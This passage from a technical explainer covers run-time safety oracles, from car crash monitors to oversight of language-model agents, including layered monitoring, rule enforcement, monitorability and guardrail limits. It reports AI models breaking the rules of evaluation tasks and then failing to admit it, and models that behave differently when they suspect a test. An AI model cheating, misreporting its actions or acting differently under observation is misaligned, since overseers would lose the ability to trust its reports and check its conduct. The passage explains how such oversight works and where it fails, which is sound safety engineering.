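| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Version 5 of the network drove better, but the car as a whole was less safe with it. The network had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help, and the crashes that remained were harder to prevent. In the lightest traffic, coverage fell from 76% to 57%. An engineer who assumed coverage had not changed since version 2 would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

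These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the figures don't apply to a mature product, and Terrosi and colleagues present them only to show that the effect exists. Because it does, engineers can't rely on measuring the monitor's coverage once and multiplying it by each new network's crash rate. They need to test the network and the monitor together after every retraining.

### Shared blind spots

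Many learned oracles get the same information as the component they check. For example, the safety monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs from the environment as the component. If the two have also learned from similar data, they will tend to fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their error rates will make the system look much safer than it is.

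Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and an oracle that looks for missed pedestrians would itself overlook 1%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.01% of pedestrians. In general, if both have error rate $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together:

| Correlation | Pedestrians missed by both, per million |
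|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 199 |
| 0.25 | 2,575 |
| 0.6 | 6,040 |
| 0.7 | 7,030 |

If the detector's and the oracle's errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same pedestrian 60 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The oracle misses only 1% of all pedestrians, but 60% of those that the detector misses, which are the only ones it is there to catch.

The higher correlations in the table are close to those measured between small image classifiers in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). Two networks with the same training data had a correlation of about 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.74 on photographs of animals and vehicles. Separate training data reduced these to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the network's architecture or starting weights made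 almost no difference.

On the one-eighth of photographs where the networks were most confident, the correlation was at least 0.99. Some of these shared errors may be wrong labels in the dataset, but the result is still worrying for any oracle that trusts two confident networks because they agree.

Different training data can't remove the problem, because some inputs are hard for every network. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this variation in difficulty. Suppose 10% of pedestrians appear in fog, and two networks each miss 10% of those and none of the others. Each network misses 1% overall. Even if their errors within the fog are unrelated, both miss the same 1,000 pedestrians per million, instead of the 100 expected if their errors were independent across all pedestrians.

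Different sensors seem to help more. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, the average correlation was about 0.25. They caution that this result from toy images doesn't apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. Real sensors differ more than camera angles do. For example, radar still works when sunlight blinds a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and that miscalibration can shift positions while every sensor still appears healthy.

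The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested combined a different sensor with a written rule. It made every version of the car safer, preventing between 54% and 76% of crashes depending on the network and the traffic. However, the fall in coverage showed that the monitor was still far from independent of the network.

Researchers can also train networks to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the correlation on letters to below 0.3 this way, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A mild version of the training, which gave a correlation of about 0.5, improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

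Engineers need to check that a remedy has worked, which takes a lot of data. To show directly that two networks fail together on less than 1 in 10,000 inputs, testers need about 30,000 labelled inputs without a joint failure. The argument from independence requires them to show that the correlation is below 0.01 here, which takes about 27,000 inputs under Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. Arguing from independence therefore saves almost no testing unless there is some other reason to believe that the networks fail independently.

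For self-driving cars, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that even in their most favourable case, it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images to show that a perception system is clearly safer than a human driver. Using two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

### Who checks the oracle?

An oracle is a program, so it can have faults. If another oracle checks it, that one needs checking too, and so on. This regress is harmless if each checker is simpler than the thing it checks. In the lane-change study, a classifier assesses traffic, and its assessments are tested against a check of whether two simulated vehicles touched. An engineer can read the contact check and test it exhaustively on small cases. The regress is a problem when one learned oracle checks another, because neither is easier to verify.

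Littlewood and Rushby give a mathematical argument for ending the chain with an oracle simple enough to be perfect, meaning that it will never miss a violation of its property. Let $f_A$ be the rate at which the main system fails, and $p_B$ the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Then

$$\text{rate of undetected failures} \leq f_A \times p_B$$

The probability that the system fails can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The monitor is either perfect or imperfect for its whole life, so learning that it is imperfect doesn't make the system any more likely to fail in the next hour. Multiplying the two error rates would not be valid, because the monitor may make errors in the same situations as the system. The product is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

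If the system fails once in 10,000 hours and assessors put the probability that the monitor is imperfect, $p_B$, at 1 in 1,000, undetected failures happen at most once in 10 million hours. Assessors judge $p_B$ from evidence such as a formal proof and a long series of tests without errors. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* likewise restricts the result to components simple enough that they could realistically be perfect. The lane-change classifier doesn't qualify because it is known to make mistakes. Its $p_B$ is therefore 1, and the bound is no lower than it would be without a monitor.

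Parts shared by the system and the monitor need a separate term in the calculation. If both use the same sensor, and that sensor causes an undetected failure once in a million hours, the total in the example rises to 11 undetected failures in 10 million hours. The sensor then accounts for nearly all of the risk, so a better proof of the monitor would hardly change it.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) combines learning and proof by learning a monitor and then using model checking to verify it against a probabilistic model of the system. Allowing an inconclusive verdict for borderline risks made the monitors 2 to 5 times smaller. The proof depends on the model, so someone still has to compare the model with the real system.

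A monitor that meets its specification can still cause harm if it checks the wrong property. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor was specified to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they struggled to recover.

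Efforts to avoid false alarms can be just as dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel monitor, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers did this to prevent false alarms. One of the fuel computers was computing the right commands but couldn't send them to the pumps, yet the system still classed it as healthy.

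For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby recommend a simple monitor that checks how the fuel is distributed between the tanks. It could have warned the pilots much earlier, and a false alarm would only have sent them to their standard checklist. For Flight 903, they doubt any monitor of that kind would have been reliable enough, and suggest redesigning the data connection instead.

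## Run-time oracles for language models and agents

A language model produces text in response to a prompt. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, so that it can act as well as answer. Both fit the loop of generator, system and oracle, but their traces differ:

| | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test generator | Writes prompts | Writes tasks and sets up the files and accounts they involve |
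| System under test | The model | The model, its tools and the program that connects them |
| Trace | A prompt and a response | A sequence of messages, tool calls and results |
| What the oracle judges | The text | Mainly the actions |

Some requirements on an agent need no understanding of language. "The agent never deletes a file without approval" mentions only two kinds of event, deletions and approvals, and a log of the agent's actions can include both. For a file $f$, the formula is

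$$(\neg\text{delete}(f)\ U\ \text{approve}(f)) \vee \Box\,\neg\text{delete}(f)$$

The second part covers files that nobody ever approves for deletion. A deletion before the approval violates the formula. An approval satisfies the formula permanently, so a company that wants a new approval for every deletion needs a stricter rule.

Nobody has a formula for deciding whether an answer is harmful. The same explanation of how a lock fails can help a locksmith or a burglar, so an oracle has to judge both the wording and the context. People can do this, but they can't review millions of responses, so developers often use another language model as the oracle.

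### A language model as the oracle

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) fully automates the testing of language models. One model writes the tests, the model under test responds, and a third model judges each response.

The generator combines three features: 14 safety categories (such as financial crime or animal abuse), six writing styles (such as slang or role-play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). This gives 420 combinations, and the tester chooses how many prompts to generate for each. If 420 is too many, the tool can select a subset that still includes every pair of values from different features, and 84 combinations are enough for this.

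OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generates the prompts from examples of each category, style and technique. It can also search recent news, because fixed collections of test prompts go out of date. Ugarte and colleagues found that one such collection had 839 entries about drugs but only one mention of fentanyl, now the leading cause of drug-related deaths. Developers can also train new models on published prompts, which makes those prompts much less useful as tests.

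The oracle judges each response "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is a partial oracle because it can answer "unknown", and a person can review those responses.

In an evaluation on nine models, ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe responses as a fixed collection of the same size, and access to recent news increased the number significantly. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate oracle, ahead of the newer GPT-4 and of LlamaGuard, a model built to detect unsafe text. These models are now old, so the ranking doesn't show which one to use today, but it does show that a more capable model isn't always a more accurate oracle.

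The comparison with the fixed collection depends on the oracle's accuracy, because its verdicts determine how many responses count as unsafe. The generator also had an advantage on GPT-3.5, because its examples were prompts that had already produced unsafe responses from that model. The oracle and the model under test may also share blind spots if they have learned from similar text.

### Judging an agent by its actions

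An agent's final message may not match what it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five sometimes tried to break the rules of the task. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). An oracle that relies on an agent's own report would therefore miss many violations.

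Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, use an oracle that reads the whole trace. They write one turn of a conversation as

$$u\ [t\ a\ f]^*\ r$$

where $u$ is the user's message, $t$ the agent's reasoning, $a$ a tool call, $f$ the feedback from the tool and $r$ the agent's final response. The star means that the part in brackets can occur any number of times. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, the agent might list the files, delete three of them and reply "Done". The deletions appear only in the bracketed part. A trace can contain many turns, and the oracle needs all of them because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something harmful.

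Each test targets one risk, such as a leak of confidential data, and the oracle returns one of four verdicts:

- **Triggered:** the harmful outcome actually occurred.
- **Refused:** the agent declined.
- **Evasive:** the agent avoided the request without declining it.
- **Clarifying:** the agent asked a question instead of acting.

Only "triggered" counts as a failure, so an agent that writes something alarming but takes no harmful action can pass. That would be wrong for a chatbot, but it makes sense when the test checks for leaked data or deleted files.

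On 200 traces that people had also labelled, the oracle's F1 score for "triggered" against the other verdicts was 93.2%. An oracle could get this score by catching every failure with 13% of its alarms false, or by raising no false alarms and missing 13% of the failures. A team that wants to stop harmful actions would much prefer the first, while a team that uses the oracle to rank models might not care. The score also comes from tests designed to cause failures, and nearly half of the runs with the paper's own test methods did fail. The oracle's precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where failures are rarer.

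### A rule that stops an action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for rules that a program enforces while an agent works. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions under which it applies) and an enforcement (what happens then). Their example is an agent with access to a bank account:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
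- **Check:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforcement:** ask the user.

Suppose the user has a son called Bob and a new colleague called Bob, and asks the agent to send $100 to Bob:

| The agent's next action | Trigger? | Recipient outside the family? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Bob's account | No | – | The agent continues |
| Transfer $100 to the son | Yes | No | The transfer goes ahead |
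| Transfer $100 to the colleague | Yes | Yes | The agent waits for the user's answer |

The rule only has to compare the recipient's account with a list of family accounts, not determine which Bob the user meant. Someone has to keep that list accurate. If the user did mean the colleague, the interruption adds one click.

Other enforcements stop the agent, make it take a different action or have the language model reconsider its plan. In each case the program acts before the tool call and the agent can wait for the verdict, so lead time is much less of a problem than it is for a car, which keeps moving while its monitor computes.

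Checking the conditions also adds little delay. It took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for an agent that writes and runs code, whose tasks took about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for one that controls a robot arm, whose tasks took about 10 seconds. If the enforcement is a question to the user, the agent waits until the user answers.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories the programs did not contain the fault that the instructions had asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

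For the robot arm, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so it lost about one in 13 of those it would otherwise have finished. That is a modest loss if the hazards are serious.

These results are for known risks, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test data. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples, then tested those rules on new cases. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs. For the robot arm, their precision was 96% but their recall was only 71%. Some rules were too narrow, such as one on sensitive files that covered only files named in the examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

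### Rules with terms that need judgement

Many requirements have the form of a rule but contain terms that a simple program can't evaluate. Singapore's railway regulations forbid passengers to chew gum on railway premises. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, write this as

$$\text{InRailway}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\text{ChewGum}(x)$$

and give each term a description in ordinary language. A language model reads the text and decides whether each term is true, false or unknown for each person in it. An ordinary program then applies the logic.

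In one test story, Alex chews gum on a crowded train, the train jolts, and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. Both terms of the rule, being on the train and chewing gum, are true for Alex, so Alex broke the rule. The stranger is also on the train, but the story doesn't mention whether the stranger was chewing gum, so that term is unknown and the program draws no conclusion about the stranger. A simpler system that treated everything unmentioned as false would have concluded without evidence that the stranger didn't break the rule.

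A researcher spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. Zhang and colleagues then asked 13 language models to find violations in 304 stories, of which 280 contained one. A story counted as a violation if either the model or the rules flagged it:

| Model | Violations found, alone / with rules | Safe stories cleared, alone / with rules | Time per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% / 94% | 87% / 83% | 15.8 s |
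| GPT 4.1 | 58% / 81% | 96% / 91% | 3.1 s |
| Qwen max | 56% / 86% | 91% / 91% | 3.0 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% / 87% | 100% / 83% | 2.7 s |

Because either flag was enough, adding the rules could only increase the violations found, never remove a false alarm. The gains are still large, between 16 and 50 percentage points across the 13 models. The effect on false alarms is harder to judge because there were only 24 safe stories. For Gemini, the drop from 100% to 83% amounts to about four stories.

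RvLLM takes seconds, compared with milliseconds for AgentSpec, because a language model has to interpret the text before the program can apply a rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the added false alarms to this interpretation step. In this experiment, the same model answered the question and interpreted the story for the rules.

RvLLM can also check a model's answers against each other. If a model answers that 15.2 is greater than 15.12, the same must hold when both numbers are multiplied by ten, so RvLLM asks whether 152 is greater than 151.2. An answer of "no" is inconsistent with the first answer. The check uses a metamorphic relation written as a logical rule. In tests of 100 questions per model, it caught nearly all the wrong comparisons but also produced false alarms. For one model, seven of the ten inconsistencies were on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

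### Several oracles in sequence

Developers who monitor agents at scale can't afford to have a powerful model read everything. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises a four-layer system that OpenAI described in October 2026. The first layer consists of small classifiers that detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. They are cheap to run, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged conversations, reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence.

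OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer, so it can estimate what that layer misses. The sample is small, however. If the first layer missed 20 incidents, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

For internal coding work and the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI skips the first layer and has the reviewer check at the end of each turn, among other times. It is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A later review can consider much more context than a rule that runs before each tool call, but the agent may already have done something irreversible. The two methods therefore work best together, with rules for the few irreversible actions and later review for everything else.

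### Two meanings of monitorability

In temporal logic, a formula is monitorable if a verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) instead defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

| | In temporal logic | In AISI's sense |
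|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A formula | An AI system |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | A matter of degree |
| How to find out | Analyse the formula before any run | Test the system with monitors |
| Can a new version of the system change it? | No | Yes |

A requirement can be monitorable in one sense and not in the other. The rule on deletions is monitorable in the logical sense for any agent. But if an agent deletes files by running a long script, and the log records only that a script ran, a monitor may not be able to detect the deletion. The requirement "every request eventually gets a response" is not monitorable in the logical sense, even if every step the agent takes is visible.

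Much of the evidence about an agent comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a way to measure monitorability and finds that monitors that read this reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and the leading models tested were generally but not perfectly monitorable. The more recent *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A monitor's accuracy on one model is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy on the next.

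### When a model suspects a test

Testing has so far relied on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This was reasonable for K9's controller, because nothing in the program responded to being tested. A car's neural network may drive differently in a simulator, but only because the images look different. A language model, however, can detect signs of a test in its input, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to break a rule, and may behave differently as a result.

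AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. An aware model with perfect invariance would still give trustworthy test results.

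The evidence on invariance is limited. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 in its automated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse.

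A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could distort test results substantially. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 10% of real ones, the violation rate will be 0.29% in testing and 1.81% in use, about six times as high. Testing could also overstate the violation rate, if a model takes more risks because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real.

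A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which mostly weakens "satisfied" verdicts. A violation in a test still shows that the model can break the rule, but a long series of satisfied tests may show only how it behaves when it suspects one. More tests of the same kind make the estimate more precise but not more relevant to real runs. The difference between test runs and real ones also breaks the guarantees of conformal prediction.

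Run-time verdicts don't have this problem, because the oracle judges the system's behaviour in actual use. If an agent behaves better because it knows about the monitor, users still get the better behaviour for as long as the monitor runs. Developers still need tests, because they can't wait for dangerous situations to arise in use.

They can make tests more realistic instead. Anthropic builds some scenarios from transcripts of real internal work, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company acknowledges that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

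Testers can also use invariance as a metamorphic relation. They run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and expect the same behaviour. A difference shows that test results are not a reliable guide to the model's behaviour outside tests. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

### The NIST proof

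Another argument against relying on tests before release comes from mathematics. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that it presents as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails, the filters and other checks that are supposed to block forbidden prompts. The argument has three premises:

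1. Every decision that an AI system makes is a computation. A guardrail therefore acts as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
3. The guardrails are a finite, fixed set of rules.

The theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can't verify. Vassilev concludes that for any fixed set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them.

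The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. The statement is "no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs the prompt $x$". There are only finitely many programs that short, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and output the corresponding prompt. The search program contains the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and the rest of the program is the same for every $n$. If $n$ is a million, the number takes 20 bits, and if the rest takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020. The search program would then output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction.

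Vassilev's conclusion doesn't follow from this theorem alone. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. A filter that blocked every prompt couldn't verify the statement either, but nothing would get past it. The conclusion therefore also needs the premise that useful guardrails must let ordinary prompts through and can't always tell them from forbidden ones. Vassilev supports this premise with examples of ambiguous language. It is very plausible, but it rests on experience with language and guardrails rather than on Gödel's logic.

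Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case. A finite list could in principle name every forbidden prompt, but nobody could compile it because there are far too many possible prompts to check.

The practical advice doesn't depend on settling this. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The test generator and the oracle therefore keep running after release, and developers use each failure to improve the oracle. The theorem still applies because an updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

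Rules on actions help limit damage because they don't depend on recognising a forbidden prompt. If a monitor can recognise a tool call as a deletion, it can hold the call until somebody approves it, regardless of what text led the agent to attempt it.
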